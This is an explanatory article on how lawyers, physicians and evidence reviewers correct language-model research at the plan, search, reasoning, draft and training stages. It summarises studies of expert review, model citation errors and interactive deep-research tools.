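# Expert correction of language-model reasoning in legal and medical research

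## Where experts can intervene when a language model does research

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in response to a request. Lawyers, physicians and medical evidence reviewers now use these models to search for sources, work through problems and draft answers. The models make mistakes at every stage, and the professional who signs the result is responsible for it. In human-in-the-loop correction, a person changes the model's plan, reasoning, sources or draft, and the model continues from the change. How much a correction achieves depends a good deal on when the person makes it, which in turn depends on how the research proceeds.

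### Legal research and medical research

Legal researchers start with a client's facts and look for the law that governs them. Constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions are primary sources. Commentary on them, such as a textbook, is secondary and never binding. Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide* separates mandatory (or controlling) authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow or ignore. A higher court's decision in the same jurisdiction is mandatory, while a decision from a neighbouring state is at most persuasive, even if its facts match closely.

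Law students learn to structure an analysis as issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) identify rule and application as the hardest steps. To select the rule, a lawyer has to respect the ranking of sources, prefer a special law to a general one, and use the version in force when the events happened. To apply a precedent, she has to separate the judgment's binding rule (ratio decidendi) from the judge's incidental remarks (obiter dicta), although courts do not label either. She then has to decide whether the facts of the two cases are alike in ways that matter legally, which she cannot do by counting similarities.

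Before filing, she also checks her authorities in a citator, a database that lists later sources affecting a case or statute. The University of Oregon's *Updating, Reading, Analyzing, and Organizing Sources*, a chapter on legal research, treats that list as only the first step, because someone still has to determine how the later decisions affected the earlier one.

Reviewers of medical evidence face a different problem, because many studies of uneven quality may bear on one question. A systematic review follows a fixed protocol to find, select and combine all the research on a question. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) describes the procedure at Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews. The team first frames its question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO) and writes the eligibility criteria and methods into the protocol.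 It then searches as widely as it can, selects studies, extracts their data, appraises each study's risk of bias and rates the certainty of the whole body of evidence.

In a systematic review, at least two people independently select studies, extract data and rate certainty, and Cochrane will not publish a review by one person. This is because one person can miss relevant studies. Flemyng (2025), in a joint position statement for Cochrane and three other review organisations, cites an estimate that a reviewer screening abstracts without a second reviewer has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Recall, the share of relevant items that a search or screener finds, is therefore a central measure. A lawyer can often stop searching at the controlling case, but a reviewer who stops early has a biased sample.

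*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that physicians follow when diagnosing a patient. In this cycle, the physician proposes candidate diagnoses from the first findings (abduction), works out what each diagnosis would predict and which test would distinguish between them (deduction), and weighs the accumulated evidence to settle on the most probable one (induction).

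### From question to cited draft

A language model without a search tool answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*, describe the early form as "retrieve-then-read", which typically means one search of a fixed collection followed by one answer. This works when the answer is in one place, but works badly when a second search depends on the results of the first, as when a lawyer finds a promising case and then needs to know whether a later court overruled it.

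A deep research system plans, searches and reads over many steps, then writes a report with citations. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides such systems into four components: query planning splits the question into smaller ones, information acquisition finds and filters sources, memory management keeps track of interim findings, and answer generation turns them into a report. Some planners write all the sub-questions at once, which is fast but prevents them from using what early searches find. Others write each sub-question based on the last answer. The paper defines the aim as research "with minimal human supervision", so controls that let an expert step in conflict somewhat with the design.

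*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) puts the loop in formal terms. Before step $t$ the system holds a research state $s_{t-1}$: the current plan, the evidence so far and the intermediate notes. The model picks an action $a_t$ (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), the action yields an output $o_t$, and the system updates the state:

$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$

After the last step, the model writes the report from the final state. An expert who changes the state early changes the input to every later step, while editing only the finished report leaves the original error in place, along with anything else that followed from it. Zhang and colleagues observe that in multi-step retrieval, early reasoning errors can spread through all the later searches and conclusions.

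Many current models write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before an answer. The trace may include conclusions, such as that a statute applies or that a trial does not qualify. Products often show only a summary of the trace, and even the full text does not reliably show how the model reached its answer.

In law, *LawCompass* (2026) divides research among three components. A planner turns the question into subtasks. If it fails to produce a usable plan and a repair also fails, the system falls back on three standard subtasks: compiling the legal authorities, retrieving cases and analysing practical risk. An executor then searches for each subtask and summarises the results with statutory provisions and case numbers. It puts higher-ranking authority first, but only where the database supplies the ranking. A third component writes the report to a fixed template that runs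 from the issues to risk alerts and a disclaimer.

### The five points of intervention

Two invented questions serve as examples. The first is whether a landlord in an imaginary state may keep a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting. The tenant moved out in March 2024 after four years, and the legislature amended the deposit statute in July 2024. The second, for a systematic review, is whether a supervised walking programme reduces falls among adults over 75 who live at home, compared with usual care.

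An expert can intervene at five points in the model's work on either question. "Bidirectional feedback" refers to the exchange of information between the expert and the model at each point.

| Point | From the system to the expert | From the expert to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | Clarifying questions; a proposed list of subtasks | Missing facts, scope, eligibility criteria, an edited plan |
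| Running search | Progress so far; queries tried and sources opened | New search terms, sources to add or drop, an order to stop |
| Reasoning | Interim conclusions and the grounds given for them | A corrected inference, a distinction the model missed |
| Draft and its sources | Claims with links to passages | Changed text, a replaced or rejected citation |
| Later training | A later model that answers differently | Worked examples, labels, preferences between answers |

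The tenant's lawyer mainly adds a date to the plan. The model proposes to find the deposit statute, and she changes this to the statute as it stood in March 2024. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) mentions work on "point-in-time" retrieval, which would fetch the law as of a given day, but someone still has to know which date applies. The medical reviewer narrows "older people" to those over 75, excludes care-home residents and specifies the outcome as falls, not fear of falling. Commercial products support this kind of change. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a proposed plan that the user can review and modify before the research begins.

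While the search is running, the expert can steer it by changing what the model searches for or considers. The lawyer notices that most of the cases on screen come from the neighbouring state and confines the search to her own. The reviewer sees that every query uses the word "walking" and adds "gait training". OpenAI's users can interrupt a running task to refine its focus or change its sources, and *InterDeepResearch* (2026) describes a research prototype that people can interrupt at any point and redirect as if in conversation. A lawyer may follow a lead wherever it goes, but a reviewer who redirects the search after seeing which way the results point reintroduces the bias that the protocol was meant to prevent. She therefore has to limit herself to changes that the eligibility criteria justify.

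The model's reasoning is harder for experts to correct than its plan or sources. If the model treats a judge's passing remark that repainting is "ordinary upkeep" as the rule of the case, the lawyer has to mark it as obiter. If it excludes a trial because the abstract doesn't mention falls, although the investigators recorded them as adverse events, the reviewer has to put the trial back before the model pools the results. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should review, correct and validate screening decisions before those decisions influence the synthesis. Few ordinary controls allow such corrections. OpenAI's list of user controls covers the plan, the progress view, the focus and the sources, but includes no way to edit an interim conclusion. *ResearStudio* (2025), an open-source system, comes closer. Its users can pause the model, edit the plan or any code or data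 file it is working from, and let it resume.

The expert can check a draft's provenance, meaning the link from each claim to the source passage cited for it. The lawyer opens a cited case and finds that it concerned smoke damage, not ordinary wear. The reviewer traces a count of falls to the trial report and finds that it comes from the three-month visit, although the protocol calls for twelve months. *ReviewPilot* (2026) presents a system that supports such checks by giving a reason for each screening decision and linking each extracted value to its source passage. In law, Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like* lists linked citations, a log of the questions explored and sources consulted, and warning flags on cases that later courts overruled or criticised. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it does not measure how many errors lawyers catch with these features.

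Later training is the slowest route. Developers can train a model further on examples that experts wrote or verified, or on experts' choices between competing answers. Ren and colleagues call expert-written data the gold standard, but they add that its cost drives many developers to use text from stronger models instead. A correction made during work may never be used for training; on OpenAI's service, for instance, this depends partly on the user's data settings. Training on the correction also doesn't help the tenant's lawyer with her current case, though it can help later users, or harm them if she was wrong.

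### Correcting and approving

An expert can correct a model by supplying information it lacked, such as a date, a search term, or a reason why a case does not apply. An expert can also simply approve or reject a finished output. Both are commonly called human oversight, but a correction conveys much more information. A rejection alone doesn't identify the error, such as an outdated statute or wrong arithmetic, and an approval doesn't show whether the expert read the sources. Interfaces that require only approval make it easy for experts to accept wrong outputs, which is called overreliance.

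Many products combine correction with approval. Thomson Reuters describes a research tool that invites correction by asking clarifying questions and adapting to the answers, and a drafting tool that marks its suggested changes for the lawyer to "accept or dismiss". *ResearStudio* makes a related distinction between work the model leads, while the person audits it and adds knowledge, and work the person leads, delegating well-defined subtasks to the model. The first arrangement becomes mere approval if the person stops adding anything.

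In their position statement, Flemyng and colleagues require human oversight and hold authors accountable for the whole review. They also ask authors to report any use of AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as those about eligibility, risk of bias, data extraction and certainty ratings. A reviewer's corrections would have to address these judgements, and signing off on the final text does not check each one separately.

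### Three comparisons

Whether a person and a model do better together depends on whether the pair is compared with the person alone, the model alone, or whichever of the two does better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and a gain over both "synergy". They illustrate the difference with one group's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI system on different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

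| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% correct | 81% correct |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Pair against person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Pair against AI alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Pair against the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

In the hotel-review task, people made the AI's answers worse, but the first comparison alone would make that result look like the greater success. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

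Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Pairs outperformed the stronger party by 0.46 when that was the person, but trailed it by 0.54 when it was the AI. In some later medical experiments, the model alone also outscored the physicians who used it.

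These averages apply only partly to legal and medical research. The experiments predate current deep research systems, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In more than 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which is closer to approving an answer than to redirecting a search or correcting an inference midway. On tasks that asked people to create something open-ended, as a legal memo does, the human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the two working alone (0.19), but with only 34 results the interval included zero.

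Each comparison is useful for a different practical question. Where the law or professional rules require a person to decide, the person alone is a fair baseline, and augmentation is worthwhile. A hospital or law firm that wants to know whether an expert's check improves the model's output needs to compare the pair with the model alone. Only the third comparison shows whether the pair is worth choosing over the better of its two members, and it cannot be made without testing the model alone.

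## What experts find wrong and what they add

Several research teams have asked specialists to review model output in their own fields and write down their objections. The specialists objected mostly to material that the models had misunderstood or left out, but they missed some errors that anyone could have caught by checking a library catalogue.

### Misread studies and missing references

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by ten headache specialists with summaries by three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet (version not stated). The specialists worked at academic headache centres in the United States and Canada and averaged 21.9 years of medical experience. Each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with references and without AI help.

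The models answered the same ten questions in early 2025, using retrieval-augmented generation. The system turned each question into a search of PubMed, a database of medical literature, and fetched abstracts. It then discarded the irrelevant ones, summarised the rest and combined the summaries into one text.

Each specialist then graded all four summaries for five questions other than her own, without knowing who or what had written them. This produced 50 sets of grades covering 200 summaries. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, graders started from ten and took off a point for each flaw, but they rated usefulness directly.

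| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Graders preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of the 50 comparisons. They correctly identified it as the human one in 32 (64%), compared with about 25% expected from guessing, and chose Sonnet's summary in half of the 18 they got wrong. None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet were statistically significant, although usefulness came close (p = 0.057). This doesn't establish that the two were equally good, because the sample was small and the tests treated the 50 grades as independent even though each grader supplied five of them.

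Five specialists graded each summary, but Lozano and colleagues don't report how far they agreed. This omission matters because the team had found low agreement among clinicians in earlier work. They suspected that mixing specialties was partly to blame, so they confined this study to headache medicine.

The graders objected mainly that the models misread the cited literature, omitted key concepts and missed critical references. The specialists' own summaries lost the fewest points on all three counts. But Sonnet lost fewer points than the specialists for unsupported statements, and none for made-up citations. This may be because the specialists made some claims from experience without giving a source. Several graders took a missing reference as a sign of expert opinion.

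The written comments were more specific than the scores. Some summaries gave doses that researchers had tested in trials but that clinicians do not use, such as 120 mg of atogepant, a migraine drug. A reader who checked such a dose against the cited trial would find it there and accept it. One grader said that the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but repeated mistakes from poor ones. Others objected to lists of findings with no recommendation, and to foreign-language references where good English ones existed.

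The system read only abstracts, so it could not have used details from the body of a paper, and some of these complaints reflect that limit rather than the models' judgement. One grader who correctly identified the specialist's summary still thought GPT-4o's might be more useful, because it gave dosing ranges.

### Seven categories of error

Such grades and comments are hard to compare across studies without a shared list of errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) provides one for systems that answer questions about scientific papers. Two experts, one in aeroacoustics and one in non-destructive testing, wrote 68 questions about their own published papers. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model small enough to run on local computers, answered them using passages retrieved from those papers. The experts commented on each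 answer, and the team sorted the comments into 20 error patterns under seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The model reported differences of up to 16% between two sets of results; the paper gave a range of 1% to 14%. |
| Hallucination (invented content) | It expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem"; the term means blade-vortex interaction, a source of rotor noise. |
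| Incomplete answer | Asked for the main limitations of a satellite model, it left out the central one, that the number of satellite combinations grows exponentially. |
| Question interpretation | Asked how diffractive optics are made, it described their properties and uses. |
| Synthesis | It named a theme common to "all three papers" when it had four, and drew on the fourth. |
| Formatting | It referred to points A and B without defining them. |
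| System failure | It claimed that a paper did not state the design of a microphone array, which was the paper's whole subject. |

An expert can fix a wrong number by checking it, but she can notice an omission only if she knows what should have been there. The answer about diffractive optics shows a similar difficulty. Every sentence in it was roughly true, so a fact-check would have found little to correct.

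A developer who specialises in language models also labelled the comments on all 68 answers. The experts and the developer had 20 labels in common; the experts used another 15 and the developer another 14. Only the experts marked answers as inconsistent with themselves, vague, or misleading because of a small omission.

In one case, the model described how engineers tested a microphone array before using it, but left out the first test, from which they had learned the most. The expert labelled this a chronological error, while the developer wrote that the answer lacked detail and crucial information. The expert's label is more useful for making a correction because it identifies the missing step in the sequence.

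The developer used some labels that the experts did not, including a missed main point, an invented table and information missed from a real one. Some of the difference is only in wording, since the experts' "incorrect notation" overlaps with the developer's "referenced wrong equation or math symbols". More importantly, the developer was labelling feedback that the experts had already written, so the comparison shows how the two groups classify a complaint, not which errors a developer would miss when working alone.

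### What experts overlook

Martin-Boyle and colleagues then tried the scheme on ten more scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each asked twelve questions about three of their own papers, commented freely on the answers, and then reviewed them again using a checklist based on the categories.

Without the checklist, all ten experts noticed that the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. With the checklist, eight found invented citation details according to the paper's tally, although its text names only five of the eight. The checklist directed the experts' attention to something they could easily verify but had taken for granted, rather than giving them new knowledge of their field.

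These reviewers were unusually well placed to catch errors because they had written the papers themselves. A lawyer checking a summary of a case she has never read is less able to catch them, especially omissions. One of the scientists worried that a reader who doesn't know the paper can't tell when the model has left out an important section.

Models can also benefit from being told where to look. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a November 2025 test of GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models appraised 24 papers on whether a virus resembling mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in humans. A clinician-scientist in training had found 13 contradictions within the papers, such as figures that differed between sections.

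When the models received whole papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of the 13, and the other two models found none. The researchers then supplied only the sections that contained the contradictions. GPT-5 now found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. (Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of technical limits.)

An expert who suspects a problem may therefore be able to help by sending the model to the right page, without working out the answer herself. However, every passage in the second test contained a contradiction, so the test cannot show how often the models would raise false alarms in passages without one. The human evaluator's list was also incomplete. In the full papers, GPT-5 found five contradictions that the evaluator had missed, but it also reported two that it had misread or made up.

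### Errors that a reference can cure

In law, the most direct way to help a model is to give it the right statute. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) tested how much this helps in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. In the writing part of the exam, candidates read a long set of facts, identify the legal issues and argue for a conclusion. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2024 and 2025, each answered 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams.

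The models answered every question under three conditions, producing 189 answers: with the question alone, with sample questions and answers from earlier years added, and with both the samples and the relevant statutes added. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty each graded the answers in one subject. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, just above the cutoff of 25, below which a real candidate fails outright. However, the graders could not fully reproduce the official marking.

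The graders could also add comments, and did so for 104 answers. The table gives the share of commented answers that drew each complaint.

| Complaint | Question alone (36 answers) | With samples (32) | With samples and statutes (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable format | 27.8% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Missing or wrong statutes | not reported | 34.3% | 16.7% |
| Weak application to the facts | 36.1% | 31.3% | 27.8% |

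Providing sample answers largely fixed the formatting problems. With the statutes provided, statute errors fell from 11 answers to 6, though with numbers this small the drop could be chance. Neither change did much to improve how the law was applied to the facts, and complaints about this fell only slightly, staying near 30%. Commenting was optional, so the 104 answers with comments may not represent the rest.

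A law graduate checked all 3,016 mentions of laws and precedents in the 189 answers and found that 14.8% of the laws and 66.9% of the precedents were false. When Choi and colleagues added the statutes to the samples, the share of false mentions fell from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3 and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. The models' arguments improved less consistently. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 30.4 to 37.1, but the other two gained only about a point each.

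This makes sense because a statute sets out the conditions for a legal result, but someone still has to decide whether the facts meet them. In the invented dispute over the tenant's deposit, the lawyer can correct one error by supplying the statute as it stood in March 2024. If the model then treats four years of scuffed paint as damage, the statute's text may not help. She has to explain why the scuffs are more like the ordinary wear in one precedent than the smoke damage in another.

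Even the reference involved expert work, because one of the researchers, who has legal training, picked the statutes for each question with the help of published answers. The model therefore didn't have to select the rule, a step that lawyers find hard. A lawyer who only connects a model to a database of statutes should expect a smaller benefit.

The unapproved migraine doses fall in between. Someone could correct the figure from a drug label, but only after realising that a dose from a trial may not be one that doctors prescribe.

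Experts can also contribute a procedure that sets the order in which to consider possibilities and the evidence needed at each step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Transparent Reasoning in Large Language Models for Accountable Critical Tasks*, using 511 hospital notes covering 25 disease categories. They drew up "reasoning graphs" from clinical guidelines. Each graph starts from a suspected condition and branches towards specific diagnoses, with the findings that would justify each branch.

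Llama 3.3 70B named the exact diagnosis in 10.4% of cases unaided, in 10.2% with retrieved reference text and in 57.0% with the graph. Part of the gain with the graph may come from its list of possible diagnoses rather than its procedure, since the unaided model had to name the possible diagnoses itself.

Adding more expert material did not always improve results. GPT-4o scored 48.5% when given only the sequence of steps, but 31.5% when the graph also included the supporting medical facts. The models' explanations also differed greatly from the physicians'. With the full graph, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the physicians on both the reason and the diagnostic step for only 10.9% of the observations that either had used. A correct diagnosis would therefore not reliably show whether the reasoning behind it needed correction.

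### When experts disagree

The microbial oncogenesis study (oncogenesis is the development of cancer) gives reason to doubt that any one expert's judgement can be the standard for measuring a model, as it has been so far. Seven specialists in oncology, microbiology, pathology, infectious diseases and virology appraised the study's 24 papers, three to each paper.

On multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three specialists agreed in 92.3% of cases. This is a weak test, because when three people choose between two options, at least two of them always agree. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.34. The researchers considered alpha misleading with so few raters for each question and designed their own measures instead.

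The experts reached opposite conclusions in only 4 of 336 cases, such as when one concluded that a paper supported the virus's role in cancer and another that the paper refuted it. Their answers differed much more when they had to list a study's limitations in their own words, but they usually named different weaknesses that could all be true at once.

The models' lists had more in common with the three experts' combined answer than with any single expert's. This is evidence that a single expert doesn't necessarily add what a model lacks. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The models often listed many points where an expert gave one or two, and a longer list will cover more of any combined answer. The researchers also used GPT-5 as the judge and scored the combined comparison on a different scale.

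Comparing the answers by hand, the researchers counted 67 omissions in GPT-5's 75 written answers and 62 accurate points that no expert had made. Most omissions were minor, but on questions about method the models often failed to comment on sample size and were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors in a paper. They also tended to repeat the same few limitations across papers. Experts may be particularly useful for finding flaws specific to a study after a model has listed those common to studies of its type.

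The researchers conclude that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano were "indistinguishable from domain experts" on these structured tasks. They tested this by adding each model to the group of experts and checking whether overall agreement fell. A model can pass this test fairly easily when the experts already disagree. GPT-5 Nano passed despite misreading a table of results and wrongly claiming that a study lacked appropriate controls. A single expert who caught the second error would have made a valuable correction, whatever her colleagues thought about the paper's other limitations.

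Experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer looks like. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that some scientists wanted full technical detail where others called the same level of detail verbose. Some appreciated the model admitting uncertainty, while others found this frustrating. One of the headache specialists asked why a sentence needed three references when any of them would do, and another objected to two paragraphs that relied on a single source. If a model followed either correction as a general rule, the other specialist would object to its answers.

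The value of one expert's correction depends on what she corrects. If she replaces a false citation or an outdated statute, anyone can verify the change, and a second opinion adds little. If she adds a limitation that the model missed, the correction is useful but probably incomplete, because another expert would likely have named a different one. If she changes a rating of the evidence's strength, a second qualified person might change it back. In a systematic review, the second reviewer guards against this, but a lawyer or physician working alone with a model usually has no second reviewer. It helps if she records her reason and source with the change, so that a colleague can see whether she was correcting a fact or stating a preference.

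The same caution applies to the bar examination results, because Choi and colleagues had only one grader for each subject. They could not measure whether another professor would also have called the answers weak in applying the law to the facts. That complaint is harder to verify than a wrong statute number, and supplying a reference reduced it less than the other complaints.

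## Following and redirecting a search while it runs

Each step of a deep research run builds on the earlier ones, so the later someone notices an early mistake, the more steps have built on it. *ResearStudio*, for example, takes about 25 steps on a typical complex task. If a search of that length goes wrong at step 3, two more steps will have built on the error by step 5, and 22 by the time the user reads the finished report.

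In the invented deposit dispute, suppose the model decides early that the amended statute applies. It then searches for cases that interpret the amendment and never finds the older cases the lawyer needs. Correcting the date in the finished memo doesn't add those cases, so she has to repeat most of the research.

A system's own revisions may not do much to correct an early error either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, gave models pairs of prompts that differed in one fact about the user, then compared the resulting searches, drafts and reports. The recommendations often kept their general direction from draft to final report, even when the model rewrote much of the text. This is only indirect evidence that early errors persist, because the facts were not errors and nobody tried to correct them.

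### What users could not see or change

*InterDeepResearch*, published in March 2026, began with interviews of eight frequent users of deep research systems. Each participant gave a task to their preferred system and said aloud when they would want to intervene. After the report arrived, they explained how they would have liked to guide the system.

Participants found it hard to tell what the systems were doing. A user of OpenAI's product could see that it was searching for a topic or reading a page, but not exactly what it was looking for. Others couldn't see how one step depended on another. All eight wanted to steer the search as it ran, but with most products they had to wait for the report and then start another long run with a follow-up request. One described watching "helplessly" as the research drifted from what they had wanted. Participants also found it laborious to trace a conclusion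 in a long report to the passage that supported it.

*ResearStudio* (2025) includes a comparison of commercial products that fits these complaints. It lists Google's and xAI's research products as letting users intervene before the research begins, and OpenAI's and Moonshot's as not allowing this. It found no way to adjust the content during a run in any of the four. The OpenAI entry is out of date, since users can now edit the plan and redirect a running task, and the other entries may be too.

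### Showing how the steps depend on each other

*InterDeepResearch* shows the research in three linked views. A chat column lists the model's actions in order, with a short note on what it has just done and will do next. A graph connects each action to the earlier ones whose information it used. A panel of cards holds the material, such as search results, web pages and the model's notes.

To redirect the search, the user presses a stop button and types an instruction, which can include quotes from the cards. To check a statement, she selects it and presses "Trace". A separate model then searches backwards through the graph for supporting evidence until it reaches the original source.

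The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical headhunter who wants to find Chinese founders in one intake of Y Combinator, a programme that funds start-ups. She sees that the model is collecting names haphazardly, stops it and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later, after a series of "file not found" errors, she discovers that the model has made up some company names. She quotes the real list and tells the model to follow it. A medical reviewer could similarly tell the model to work from a register of clinical trials.

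The system also limits how much text the model handles at once. After the model makes notes on search results and web pages, the system replaces their full text with a pointer. Later steps therefore depend heavily on the notes, so the notes are a good place for an expert to look for misreadings.

Fifteen frequent users tried the system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each completed one task from a supplied list and then explored a question of their own. On a five-point scale, they gave the system 4.80 for making the research process clear, 4.40 for flexible steering and 4.27 for helping them find their way around the material. The graph was the highest-rated view, at 4.60. One participant wanted to delete earlier material from the model's context and another wanted to edit it directly, but the system allowed neither.

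The study had no control group, so participants could only compare the system with their memories of other products. It also didn't measure the reports' accuracy. The ratings therefore show that people liked being able to see and steer the research, but not that their steering improved it.

Even a clear display of the searches may not reveal what a report will recommend. Liu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on pairs of runs that differed in one fact, and measured how much that fact changed the search requests and the final recommendations. On their scale, 0 means no difference on average and 1 means that every pair differed in the expected direction. The search requests scored 0.15, and the final recommendations scored 0.83. In 28 pairs, the requests showed no difference and the final reports were clear enough to compare, and in 27 of those the recommendations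 differed as expected.

Other models did the labelling and could classify only 62.7% of the pairs of final reports. Still, the result suggests that an expert who reads only the list of queries could miss an important change. She would also need to see drafts or interim conclusions.

### Pausing to edit the plan

Users of *InterDeepResearch* redirect the model by sending it a message. *ResearStudio* also lets them change the files it is working from, in the following cycle:

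1. The user submits a task, and a planning model (GPT-4.1) writes a to-do list in a shared file.
2. A second model carries out the steps. A web page shows each action, search result and file change as it happens, and the user can accept or reject a search result or ask for a deeper look at it.
3. When the user sees a problem, she presses pause, and the system holds back all calls to the language models.
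4. She edits the to-do list, some code or the text that the system has extracted from a document. The system saves her version and notifies the second model.
5. She resumes the run, and the model continues from the edited files. The system keeps a record of the changes, so she can also return to an earlier version.

In the invented review of walking programmes, the reviewer might notice that the to-do list includes studies of fear of falling. She could pause the run, delete the item and resume, so that the model spends no time on those studies.

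It is less clear what happens when a user interrupts a model partway through its reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers cut off the reasoning trace at a chosen point, insert new information and let the model continue. They then measure whether the final answer is correct and how much more text the model needed to reach it.

*ResearStudio* was tested without human intervention on GAIA, a set of questions that require search and other tools. The paper gives the score as 70.9% in its text but 69.7% in its table. It acknowledges that the benefit of intervening has not yet been measured. It also warns that continuous monitoring is mentally demanding and that users need enough expertise to spot subtle errors. A typical run in the tests took about 20 minutes, which is a long time for a physician or lawyer to watch a screen.

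### Checking a report section by section

Checking a report at set points takes less attention than watching the whole run. *TSASSISTANT* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to work this way at the drug company Roche. It drafts target safety assessments, which examine whether targeting a particular gene or protein with a drug could harm patients.

A separate model researches and writes each section, on topics such as genetic evidence and clinical safety. Other models then combine the findings into an overall assessment without searching again, so if the genetic section misreports what happens to mice that lack the gene, the assessment can repeat the error. An expert can edit a section, add information, upload a source or ask the model that wrote it to revise it.

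Zheng and colleagues argue that checking section by section catches such errors before they spread. But they also say the review begins after the system has generated an initial report. By then, the overall assessment may already include the error, and the expert would have to correct it there too.

The team tested the revisions by making 12 requests, each on a separate copy of a report. A domain expert then judged every sentence that changed. A change was beneficial if it added correct information or removed an error, and harmful if it introduced an error or lost correct information.

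| Type of request | Changed sentences | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Completeness | 274 | 79.9% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Prioritisation | 113 | 66.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Consistency | 63 | 47.6% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| All | 470 | 72.6% | 22.1% | 5.3% |

Most changes were improvements, but about one in twenty made the report worse, so an expert who asks for a revision has to reread what changed. The system did worst at reconciling statements in different sections, which late corrections often require. This fits the argument for early checking, but the team did not compare early requests with late ones. The numbers also come from a single reviewer and few requests, only one of which concerned accuracy.

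### Letting the system ask

A system can also ask the user questions instead of waiting for her to notice a problem. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model did 100 research tasks twice, once alone and once with the option of asking questions.

The tasks came from an existing collection of detailed requests, each with a finished report. The team used a language model to shorten the requests so that there was something left to ask about. A model could ask one or two questions at a time, once during planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing the report. Before asking, it had to judge whether the answer was likely to be worth the interruption.

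GPT-5.1 played the user. It could see the finished report that came with the task, and it answered questions about scope and emphasis from it without revealing the text. The team then scored the new report by its resemblance to that same finished report, averaging five measures. Three of these are F1 scores, calculated separately for sentences, paragraphs and longer chunks:

$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$

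Here, $R$ is the share of passages in the finished report that closely match a passage in the new one, and $P$ is the share of passages in the new report that closely match a passage in the finished one. The other two measures compare the reports' overall meaning and their coverage of the requested topics. A high score means that the user got roughly the report she had in mind, but that report may still be incorrect.

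Asking questions raised the average score by 6.39 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). The score rose in 74.4% of the 700 combinations of model and task, but fell in 19.9%. The interval doesn't account for variation between repeated runs, so some of the individual gains and losses may be due to chance.

The team also tried allowing questions at only one stage, using two models and 30 of the tasks.

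| When the model could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| During planning only | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| During research only | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing only | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| At all three stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

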